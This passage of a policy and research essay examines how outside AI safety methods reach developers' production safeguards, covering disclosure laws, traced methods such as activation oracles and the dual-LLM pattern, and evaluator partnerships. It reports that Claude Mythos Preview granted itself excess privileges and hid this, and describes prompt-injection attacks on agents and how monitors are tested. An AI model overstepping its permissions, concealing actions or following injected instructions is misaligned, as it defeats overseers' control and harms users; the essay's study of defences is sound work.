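Such a group is plausible. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has already shared internal materials with METR, and they recommend confidentiality agreements for other details too sensitive to publish.

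### What the new laws require

Voluntary disclosure has declined after an early improvement, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what developers reveal about their models (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*). Two sets of rules now require some disclosure: California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

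| What a large developer must provide | Rule | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a justification within 30 days of any material change | SB 53 | Anyone |
| A quarterly summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | SB 53 | State officials |
| A safety framework, and each update within five business days, with a changelog | EU Code | The EU AI Office |
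| A report on each model, including how the developer has used it | EU Code | The EU AI Office |

New York's RAISE Act also requires confidential quarterly summaries. The public, including outside researchers, can therefore read the general plan, but most of the regular reports on what the company is doing go only to officials unless the company chooses to publish more.

A company's general safety plan doesn't teach an outsider much about its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The companies tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. A reader can learn which dangers will make a company look for a safeguard,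 but not which safeguards it would be willing to install.

SB 53 may even encourage this vagueness. Stelling and colleagues point out that it allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. A promise to use a particular monitor with a particular error rate is easier to break than a promise of "appropriate safeguards."

Changes to the frameworks are also hard to follow. Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and checked each important change against the company's own account of the revision. The companies that gave an account left out 30% of the changes and described another 34% too vaguely for a reader to tell what had changed. For instance, Google DeepMind once gave "2x" as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, then dropped the number in a revision that it announced as sharpening its definitions.

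Some of these omissions look like Collins's mismatched salience. People who write a changelog know what they meant to change and describe it by theme, without listing every commitment affected. That habit alone would lead them to overlook weakened and strengthened commitments about equally often. But by the stricter standard, which counts vague mentions as omissions, companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. Language models did much of the classification, and no other person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

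Anthropic has often avoided the problem by publishing a redline, a copy of the new text with every edit marked. For one revision, the redline showed all five important changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left out two. Software can produce a redline, so its contents don't depend on what the writer thinks is worth mentioning or would rather not mention. Developers could similarly publish a dated log of each safeguard version they ran and when they withdrew it. The log wouldn't explain why a version failed, but outsiders would know it had been withdrawn and could ask why.

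None of the legal duties that these three studies describe would supply the missing information about deployability. The duties concern whether a company has its risks under control, and a company can meet them fully without revealing what a monitor costs, how many harmless requests it blocks or which alternatives failed. Charnock and colleagues' list of desirable disclosures has the same gap. It covers the safeguards on models that developers use internally and how developers tested those safeguards, but not running costs, false alarms or rejected methods.

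A requirement to fill that gap could be short. For each safeguard it had built and then dropped, a developer would name the general method and state which of Nanda's four tests the safeguard had failed. Disclosing that it was too expensive to have a second model check every reply, for example, would reveal very little to an attacker. Rivals would also learn something from it, so a company would have a reason to resist unless its competitors had to do the same.

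## Which methods from outside were deployed and which were not

Developers rarely name the safeguards they dropped, but they sometimes say where they got the ones they kept, so we can trace a few published methods from their authors into a company's models. If developers often used methods written up by people with no contact at a developer, that would be good evidence that outsiders can learn from public sources which methods are deployable.

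A method used in production has to pass all of Nanda's tests while users wait for their replies, but one used to examine a model before release can be slow, expensive and often wrong, as long as the examiners sometimes learn something new from it.

Willison's blog post *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) proposed the oldest method in the table, and *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced the newest.

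| Method | Origin | Published | First reported use | Lag | Contact with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid response | An Anthropic fellow | November 2024 | Production: Anthropic's safeguards, May 2025 | 6 months | Anthropic mentored the fellow |
| Petri | Anthropic and its fellows | October 2025 | Testing: results for newer models, by January 2026 | 3 months at most | Anthropic's own |
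| Inoculation prompting | Anthropic's alignment blog | October 2025 | Training: no date given | Unknown | Anthropic published it |
| Activation oracles | MATS, Truthful AI, universities and Anthropic | 17 December 2025 | Testing: Claude Mythos Preview, by 7 April 2026 | 16 weeks | Four Anthropic co-authors |
| Window-averaging probe | McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues | 2025 | Research for production: Google's probes for Gemini, January 2026 | About a year at most | None stated |
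| Dual-LLM pattern | Willison's blog | 25 April 2023 | Production: Google's Chrome browser, announced 8 December 2025 | 31 months | None stated |

### Work that began with a mentor

Rapid response starts from the assumption that some jailbreaks will get through. After seeing a few examples of a new kind of jailbreak, the developer adapts its defences to block the whole class. Anthropic calls this a key component of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards, the stricter protections it first applied in May 2025 to a model that might help people make chemical or biological weapons.

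The method would appeal to a company because it adapts between attacks, so it needn't delay replies. A company that already trains classifiers also has most of the tools it needs. Nanda says colleagues most readily accept this kind of small addition to a running system.

Its author was hardly an outsider, though, since Anthropic says the work came from someone in its own fellowship programme. The paper seems to be *Rapid Response*, which Anthropic lists under November 2024, a month before it announced the fellowship. Either the company is using the word "fellow" loosely or the fellow contributed after the paper. Anthropic credits the fellow on a page that recruits fellows, and it doesn't explain what the method changed in the safeguards.

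Petri is even weaker evidence about outsiders. It is an open-source tool in which AI agents build test situations for another model, and Anthropic counts it among its fellows' published work. Knowledge mostly passes from Anthropic to outsiders, since anyone who installs Petri can learn how the company looks for misbehaviour. That is useful, but it doesn't teach them which methods the company can practically run on live traffic.

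In inoculation prompting, researchers train a model on examples of cheating at programming tests, but with prompts that ask it to cheat, and the model doesn't learn to cheat when nobody asks. Anthropic's summary of the experiment doesn't mention whether the company trained any released Claude model this way. A training method leaves no visible trace in a product, so outsiders would know only if the company told them.

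According to the forum post *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, the work on inoculation grew out of the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. Owain Evans, who leads the independent group Truthful AI, helped make that discovery. An outsider who documents a failure that a company can't ignore doesn't need to know which methods are deployable, because the company then has to find a remedy that fits its own systems.

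### From a paper to the Mythos audit

The same post makes a more hopeful argument. Its author had feared that only a few companies could still affect the safety of the most advanced models, then read the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic had examined the model with tools based on very recent papers, including the one on activation oracles. The post concludes that the right technique might reach the most advanced models "within weeks of being shared".

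An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal states. Researchers run the model they are investigating on some text and record its state, v, at one or more tokens. They put placeholder tokens into the oracle's prompt, followed by a question in ordinary English. Near the start of the oracle's processing, they change its own state at each placeholder, h, to

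h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where the double bars mean the length of the list of numbers when treated as a vector. This is the steering calculation again, with the strength set so that the added state is exactly as long as the one already there. The oracle then answers the question as if it had read the state.

Training one is cheap. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, it took 90 hours on a high-end chip, or $360 at an assumed $4 an hour. That is a small fraction of an Anthropic fellow's monthly computing budget.

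Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On two of three tests of this kind, the oracles did at least as well as the best method that doesn't look inside the model. On the third, having the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is" worked better.

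The Mythos audit used a descendant of this tool, an activation verbaliser, which describes a state in words without needing a question. The forum post describes an episode in which Mythos gave itself more privileges than it was allowed and then hid what it had done. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned avoiding detection, which was absent from the model's chain of thought. Verbalisers can also produce false descriptions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the techniques in the card, reports that Anthropic treated a concept as solid evidence when it recurred at different places in the text.

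The dates don't quite support "within weeks". The forum post dates the oracles paper to 17 December 2025, almost 16 weeks before the 7 April date on Anthropic's (2026) risk report on Mythos Preview. The post dates its other main example, a paper on steering with emotion vectors, to 9 April, two days after the risk report. That paper was Anthropic's own, so the company could use the method before publishing it and didn't have to learn it from outsiders.

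The oracles weren't wholly an outside method either. The post credits MATS and Evans's mentorship, but four of the paper's authors worked at Anthropic, and one of them, Samuel Marks, co-supervised the work with Evans. The paper also includes results on Claude Haiku 3.5, whose internal states people outside Anthropic can't read. Anthropic therefore had an oracle working on one of its own models before the paper came out. It had also used verbalisers to help audit Claude Opus 4.6, the frontier model before Mythos.

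The underlying idea goes back at least to 2024, when Pan and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about internal states. Measured from their paper, the lag is more than 15 months, which seems a fairer estimate for ideas whose inventors aren't working with the company.

More importantly, what the post calls deployment was testing. Suppose a verbaliser is the same size as the model it examines and writes 50 tokens about every token it inspects. Running it on a whole conversation would take about 50 times as much compute as producing the conversation. That hardly matters to an auditor, who can run it on just a few suspicious moments, but in production the verbaliser would fail Nanda's cost test.

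Outside tests and benchmarks are easy for developers to adopt because they don't require changes to the serving code. Anthropic, for example, used a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company, to measure Mythos 5's resistance to hidden instructions.

### A blog post and a browser

The dual-LLM pattern is the best example of an idea reaching production without its author's help. It addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and an AI agent follows them as if they came from its user. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, proposed splitting the work between two models. One takes the user's request and can use tools, but is never given untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

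Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The first model has an ordinary program fetch the email and store it under a name such as VAR1. It then requests a summary of VAR1. The second model writes the summary, and the program stores it as VAR2. The first model then has the program show VAR2 to the user. The first model has handled only the names, so a malicious sentence in the email can't influence it.

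Two years later, Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a system that builds on the post and fixes a flaw in it. If the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes, the second model has to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the second model return the attacker's address instead, and the first model will send the document there. In CaMeL, the first model turns the request into a short program, and an interpreter tracks where every value came from. The interpreter can then refuse to send anything to an address from an untrusted source, or ask the user first.

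Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the flaw was new to him. This suggests the DeepMind team worked from his published text without consulting him.

Google then used part of the idea in Chrome. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes a User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks whether each action the browser's agent proposes serves the user's goal, then approves or vetoes it. He says the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic. Google Cloud says the critic works with auto browse, Chrome's agent feature.

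Chrome adopted only part of the pattern. Willison's central rule was that the model in charge must never see untrusted text, but Chrome's planning model reads the web page and decides what to do next. An agent that couldn't see the page would presumably have trouble using it. Google kept the isolation only for the critic, which sees a brief description of the proposed action but not the page.

This also means the critic needs little compute. If the planner reads a 20,000-token page before each click, and a critic of the same model size reads 500 tokens, the critic adds about 2.5% to the compute used for reading. Someone who predicted in 2023 that a browser could use the full pattern would have been wrong, though they would have identified the principle worth keeping.

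In his original post, Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and would make the assistant worse to use. Two of Nanda's four tests cover these problems. Willison also rejected the alternative of asking users to approve every action, predicting that they would learn to click OK as fast as possible. Three years later, Anthropic found that its users approved 93% of such requests.

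He reached these judgements without working for a frontier developer, but he had been involved in web application security for about two decades. His success supports the idea that people can learn much of what makes a method deployable by building other kinds of software. It is little evidence that a doctoral student who has only read the literature could make the same judgements.

Google's engineers couldn't settle everything in advance either. Chrome's plan also limited which sites an agent could read and which it could act on, but the engineers started with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could do both. Parker admits that it is hard to get the balance right the first time without seeing how the limits affect users' tasks, and nobody inside or outside the company knew that yet.

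The Gemini team adapted the window-averaging probe from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote the Gemini paper. But the team reports only that its findings informed the probes in production, so Google may be running a different design. McKenzie and colleagues may also have had contacts at Google that neither paper mentions.

### Thirteen papers that no product had adopted

A study of agent security, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), is much less encouraging. It examined 59 academic papers and 21 production agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and sorted the protections into five kinds.

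| Kind of protection | Papers | Production systems, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy specification: someone writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labelling: data and tools carry labels saying how far to trust them | 8 | 0 |
| Runtime approval: the agent asks before it acts | 5 | 15 |
| Intent anchoring: software checks actions against the user's request | 5 | 0 |
| Scope configuration: someone limits what the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |

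Wang and colleagues' counts don't support their conclusion that industry and academia are badly mismatched, or their claim that the two kinds of protection academics study most have no deployments. Academics wrote most about policy specification, which two-thirds of the systems use. Intent anchoring has only as many papers as runtime approval, which 15 systems use. Some papers count under more than one heading, but 22 of the 35 entries in the table are for kinds of protection that at least 14 systems have.

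The case for a mismatch is stronger within policy specification. Claude Code and Cursor let ordinary users write rules in plain English, which none of the 13 papers proposes. Academics usually expect a developer or administrator to write the rules in a formal language and separate software to enforce them. When rules are in plain English, the agent itself often has to remember and follow them, and a prompt injection may make it ignore them. The industry's version is easier to use but less secure, so its widespread deployment doesn't show that the academics chose badly.

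The zeros are also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues relied on public documents and acknowledge that companies may have protections they don't disclose. Intent anchoring works in the background and requires nothing from the user, so it is the sort of protection a company might not mention.

Chrome's critic looks very much like intent anchoring, and Google announced it four months before the study's cut-off in April 2026, but Chrome isn't in the study's tables. Claude Code is, and its auto mode, then a research preview, may be another exception. CaMeL is one of the eight trust-labelling papers. Google hasn't deployed CaMeL's labels, so the study's zero for trust labelling may be right, but the paper helped to inspire Chrome's critic.

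The 13 papers on trust labelling and intent anchoring were also recent. All of them came out after August 2024, three in the four months before the cut-off. If their methods took as long to reach a product as the dual-LLM pattern did, the first would reach one in about April 2027.

Insiders' methods failed in this way too. CaMeL came from Google DeepMind, and Fides, another of the trust-labelling papers, came from a team at Microsoft. Both companies had agents to protect, but neither put its method into its products, at least not in its published form.

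Wang and colleagues suggest that users may not naturally think about which data sources to trust. Intent anchoring puts no burden on users, but the researchers suggest that users may not value a safeguard they can't see and may be confused when it blocks something they asked for. The study didn't test these explanations, and its categories leave out running cost.

Nanda's tests suggest simpler reasons. MELON, one of the intent-anchoring methods, runs a task again with the user's request masked and compares the two runs, which could roughly double the computation. CaMeL needs a custom interpreter, and it completed only 77% of test tasks with its security guarantee. An outsider could find these problems by applying the four tests to the papers.

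RTBAS asks for approval only when an action seems risky. In controlled experiments it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%, yet Wang and colleagues found no production system that used it. It may do worse on real work, or nobody at a company may have pursued it. An outsider can't tell which from the published results.

The study also excludes defences that work without human involvement, which leaves out most of the classifiers and probes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now run. Because it omits the defences most likely to have reached production, it can't show that academic work on automated defences fails to get there.

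### Which kind of interpretability survived

The difference between publishing and deployment is clearer in interpretability, because academics have published so much on it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that methods for interpreting a model's internals were "currently not common or known to be competitive with other evaluation techniques". It noted that Anthropic had begun to analyse internals in 2025 to study whether a model knew it was being tested and what it intended. Separately, for monitoring models in use, the report lists monitors of internal computation as an efficient way to detect deception, but says that current ones lack robustness and reliability.

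By August, some frontier developers had begun using interpretability to supplement evaluations and to monitor models as they run, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of what safety researchers should work on. Its example of monitoring is Google's work on probes. Anthropic and OpenAI have also described such monitors for their products, with Anthropic using probes and OpenAI using activation classifiers. But the Consensus says it is unclear whether newer interpretability techniques can compete with simple ones.

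The probes that were deployed are about the simplest tools in the field, and researchers were already using them on language models a decade ago. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) would have led an outsider to expect this, since it lists technical complexity as a barrier to adoption and observes that people rarely use interpretability methods when something simpler will do.

Steering has done less well, and not only because of the serving code. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a steering vector made from one set of examples often works less well on related tasks. They say this still limits steering's use in deployed models, whose users ask about many different things, and they recommend it as a complement to other methods. They cite evidence of the problem from as early as 2024, so a careful reader who knew nothing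 about how Google merges its matrix multiplications could still have doubted that steering would pass Nanda's first test, effectiveness.

Barez and colleagues also describe a more ambitious monitor that would trace how concepts inside a model lead to each word. One problem is choosing which of millions of concepts to watch. Another is that legitimate reasoning can look suspicious and cause false alarms, a problem whose size anyone can estimate with the base-rate formula. Reading seems to be quite good for ruling methods out, but it is less good for predicting which of the remaining methods a company will adopt.

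### The methods nobody hears about

We can't tell from the traced cases how much contact matters, because nearly all of them are successes. A company has reason to announce that a fellow's method protects its models, but little reason to announce that it tried one and abandoned it. Suppose, as an invented example, that outsiders have produced ten deployed methods, nine of them by people with a contact at the developer. This could have happened in two ways.

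| | Methods proposed | Deployed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: authors with a contact | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| First case: authors without one | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Second case: authors with a contact | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Second case: authors without one | 900 | 1 | 0.1% |

Contact makes no difference in the first case but multiplies the chance of deployment by about 80 in the second. Someone who sees only the ten successes can't tell the two cases apart.

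The known successes may not be typical either. Anthropic's fellowship page advertises the fellowship, so it mentions what fellows achieved. An engineer who uses an idea from a paper need not tell anyone, including the author. Willison's case is known because Parker chose to credit the pattern. People without contacts in production may have contributed more deployed methods than the public record shows, and there are surely more failures than it shows too.

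Even a perfect count would not show why methods were deployed. Contact with a developer can give a researcher knowledge, but also access to a model and somebody inside who wants the method to succeed. Karvonen and colleagues got all three from their Anthropic co-authors. Their project would have been better evidence about the role of knowledge if it had used only open models and Anthropic had still adopted the method.

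Researchers usually learn about the failures by interviewing companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how practitioners handle fairness, safety and similar concerns. It finds that companies increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines, but that these often fit poorly with particular products and development processes. Of the studies, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and question them as they go. If methods are rejected partly because of habits that engineers haven't noticed, most of this research would miss those reasons.

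Wang and colleagues avoided part of the selection problem by starting from papers and looking for products, so their study could find methods that had reached no product. Someone could extend it by recording which authors were working with a developer when they wrote their papers, adding the automated defences, and checking every year which methods had reached a product. This would take several years to be informative, since even the idea that Google publicly credited took 31 months to reach a product.

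## What partnerships with developers let outsiders learn

Formal partnerships might fill this gap in the record sooner, because a developer can let outsiders in while it is still choosing its safeguards. How much they learn about deployability depends on what they see. Testing a finished model shows them how it behaves, much of which a paying customer could discover. They can find out what the company will deploy by watching its engineers choose, for example by comparing three monitors and dropping two. But they may have promised to keep what they saw confidential, in which case other researchers learn nothing from the partnership.

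### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test AI systems, and both have voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. When NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced the American agreements, the plan was to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements to their models. By 2025 the testers were also working on the safeguards around the models.

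Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that over about a year the company gave the two government bodies prototypes of its classifiers before launch, and versions of its models with none, some or all of their protections. It also gave them details of the safeguards' architecture, internal reports on the safeguards, the detailed content policy and a record of known weaknesses. As they worked, they could see the classifier's score for each attempt to get past the safeguards. They and Anthropic were in touch every day at critical times.

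AISI's work with OpenAI ran from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could read the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse, and OpenAI switched off selected protections so they could examine one part of the system at a time. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

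Formal access can show outsiders how a company responds to problems, as well as how its finished models behave. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI dealt with some by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and some by retraining classifiers. A tester who sees a dozen such decisions learns which kinds of repair the company finds easy, much as a fellow learns her mentor's preferences from his verdicts on her designs.

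The testers may also have seen a design fail. Anthropic says one of their discoveries led it to fundamentally restructure its safeguards instead of patching the flaw, but it doesn't describe the new structure. If that structure was the exchange classifier, the testers could have known about it at least four months before Anthropic published the design in January 2026.

But the institutes were testing whether attackers could beat the safeguards, which is only the first of Nanda's four tests. Neither company mentions showing them what a safeguard cost to run, how often it interrupted ordinary users, or which designs the serving engineers had rejected. Anthropic's internal reports may have covered some of this. If they didn't, a tester could leave with a good idea for a stricter monitor without knowing whether it would be too expensive to run.

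The public learned much less than the testers did. AISI and NIST both referred readers to the companies' own blog posts for an account of what had changed. Those posts describe the flaws in general terms, which is sensible, but they describe the repairs almost as generally. Neither post sets out what the institutes' staff may repeat to other researchers.

Another partnership put a safeguard into production. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier for nuclear misuse that the company developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Anthropic runs it on Claude's traffic and says early data suggests that it works well on real conversations. The company promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. It has also published a fuller account on a public blog. Evidently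 a company can publish how it built a safeguard with a partner, even on a sensitive subject like nuclear weapons.

### Days instead of weeks

Many testers get less time than the four months AISI had. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that connection limits how many requests they can send. In January, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) had similarly complained that evaluators of dangerous capabilities often get little information as well as little time.

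These limits would particularly hamper anyone measuring false alarms. Showing that a monitor meets the invented service's target of nine in a million takes about 330,000 harmless conversations. If the connection allowed 1,000 conversations an hour, the test would take two weeks of continuous running. In three days, a tester could run 72,000 conversations, and even if the monitor flagged none, she could conclude only that its false-alarm rate was probably below 42 in a million.

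Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get little time and limited access because companies don't have to let them in. As a result, he said, "you have to stay on their good side". This gives testers a reason not to dwell on how many harmless requests a new product blocks.

Some evaluators want to test models during training instead of just before release, mainly because they worry that a model could do harm while still in the laboratory. Starting earlier would also help them learn which safety methods are deployable. A company has usually settled on its safeguards by a few days before launch, so a tester who arrives then doesn't see how it chose them.

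### Evaluators inside the company

METR, the independent evaluator that Nanda credits with understanding developers well, has had several kinds of access to them. The most relevant were two short visits to study safeguards in operation. In one, according to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October 2026, which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee carried out.

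METR has therefore seen this kind of safeguard at two companies, which should help it tell general constraints from those specific to one company. The lessons may not apply to customers' products, though. Monitors of internal agents interrupt the company's own staff rather than customers who could cancel their subscriptions, so a developer may tolerate false alarms there that it would not accept in ChatGPT or Claude.

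METR's longest visit examined the speed of Anthropic's research rather than its safety methods, but it is still the clearest case of how much an outsider can see but not publish. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time staff and 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

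In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The evaluators write that they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

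Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and might show other developers how to go faster. That argument is strong for training methods but much weaker for safeguards, since a rival that copied a cheaper monitor would mostly become safer.

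METR kept the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Where evidence is missing, readers can see from the table that Anthropic withheld it, which they couldn't tell from a gap in an ordinary system card. This method is limited because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

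Evaluators can also notice when a public document is vaguer than the private version. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic let METR read a private version of its August report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a developer similarly announced that a monitor added less than 2% to its costs, an outsider wouldn't know whether to plan for 0.2% or 1.97%.

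Full access did not resolve every question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Readers given all the data would have had the same trouble, probably with less help from the people who produced it.

### Which employee the evaluator resembles

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and began giving METR what it calls employee-like access, an arrangement separate from the study of research speed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's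 own risk assessment teams.

How much evaluators learn about deployability depends on which employees' access they share. Risk assessors judge whether the safeguards are adequate for a model's dangers, but they don't maintain the serving code. An evaluator with the same access could know everything about a monitor's miss rate and still have little idea why another team rejected the previous monitor.

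Anthropic also withholds some information from METR, including customer data and model architecture. Without customers' conversations, the evaluators can't use real cases to learn where reviewers draw the line on refusals. Without details of the architecture, they may miss part of the reason why steering is hard to install and a classifier of finished text is easy. Anthropic has obvious reasons for both exclusions, but the exclusions cover two of the subjects that outsiders most need help with.

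Reuters describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Narrowly defined investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute in public |
| Third, including METR | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second level |

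Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and it can make only narrow redactions. This is better than in the earlier study, where Anthropic could remove anything non-public. About two days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. The companies also choose their reviewers, so other researchers depend on what those reviewers can tell them.

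An outsider may not learn much by asking around at METR. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they refer to by a codename. Their colleagues may not know which company they are working with. This is a good way to keep a developer's trust, but it can keep knowledge from the rest of METR as well as from outsiders.

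### Developers testing each other

Staff at one frontier developer are outsiders at the others, but they know how to run a model for millions of users. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own alignment tests on the other's released models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their results in August.

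The exchange was useful for comparing how the models behaved, but it was a poor way to learn about safeguards. Each company relaxed some of the protections outside its models so they wouldn't interfere with the tests. That was reasonable for testing the models themselves, but it removed much of what someone studying deployability would want to see. Neither company had to explain to the other how it had chosen a classifier or what it cost.

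AI companies seem to learn about one another's methods mainly from public documents. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, often talks to researchers at AI companies who study competitors' papers, system cards and risk reports for practical help with problems such as monitoring. The alternative, sharing details privately with a competitor, is very hard both socially and legally, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She says private programmes for sharing evidence between developers have been tried and proved very difficult.

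Cotra adds that these documents usually lack the detail that would make them more helpful. The objection that publication helps only readers with the right background can't fully explain this, because engineers at a rival developer have that background. If they too find the documents thin, the documents must be partly at fault. Cotra is reporting her impression of conversations, and she wants companies to publish more. But the Anthropic team rebuilt Google's probe from the published paper, which shows that such readers can reproduce a method when the paper is detailed enough.

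### What better access would convey

A secondment would bring an outsider closest to the work. A researcher from a university or non-profit might spend six months on the team that maintains a company's safeguards or serving code. She would see proposals fail and hear the arguments. Unlike most fellows, she might also learn the chores and habits that the team never mentions.

A developer could refuse because the outside researcher would learn about the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR. The developer would also have to trust the security of the researcher's employer. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information.

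Confidentiality agreements work well for a figure such as a blocking threshold, which the visitor can avoid repeating, but badly for judgement. Back at her non-profit, she might tell a colleague that his monitor isn't worth another month's work and refuse to say why. He would learn something about the company's limits even though she had revealed no document. Outside researchers would gain most from this sort of advice, but a company's lawyers would find it very hard to police.

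Private interviews need less trust than a secondment. According to Reuters, METR proposed in October that developers let evaluators interview staff privately. It also called for timely publication and openness about redactions. An engineer might explain in an hour why her team dropped a safeguard, even if nobody had written the reason down. The interviews would be informative because staff could speak without a manager listening, though companies may fear what staff would say.

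A production-like test system would let outsiders learn by trial and error. A researcher would submit her monitor, and the company would run it on a copy of its serving system with recorded or realistic traffic. The company would then report the added cost, the delay and the rates of missed attacks and false alarms, without showing her any conversations or code. OpenAI has built special configurations of its safeguards for AISI, so something similar is possible, but those configurations required custom engineering for a single partner.

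Developers would worry about attackers using such a service to practise. They could restrict it to known researchers and return only a pass or a fail on each test. That wouldn't hide the limits for long. If a researcher knows that the company's cost limit is somewhere between 0% and 10%, she can submit a monitor that adds 5%, then one that adds 2.5% or 7.5% depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. After n submissions the remaining uncertainty is

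10 / 2ⁿ percentage points

so three submissions narrow the limit to a range of 1.25 points, and ten to about a hundredth of a point. A company that wanted to keep the figure secret would have to ration submissions. It would do better to publish the cost limit, which is of little use to an attacker, and ration only the tests that reveal what the safeguards miss.

The system could measure how much a monitor slowed the replies, but not whether four other teams would agree to install it. To report that, the company would have to attach a short comment from an engineer, and engineers' time may be what it least wants to give up.

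Publishing rejected methods, along with the reasons for rejecting them, would reach far more people than a secondment or a test system. Readers could see which methods failed because of a budget that might since have grown. Evaluators already inside a company could collect this information, so one with busy engineers and scattered records wouldn't have to write the history itself.

Companies would be reluctant to publish their reasons for abandoning a safeguard, because the information could help rivals and because, after an accident, a public note that the company had dropped a safeguard over its price would look terrible. A delay would make the information less useful to rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give some sensitive details about their internal models to auditors and regulators first, and to the public after a short wait. The same could work for abandoned safeguards.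 After a year, a block rate would be nearly worthless, but the reason a method failed would usually still be worth reading.

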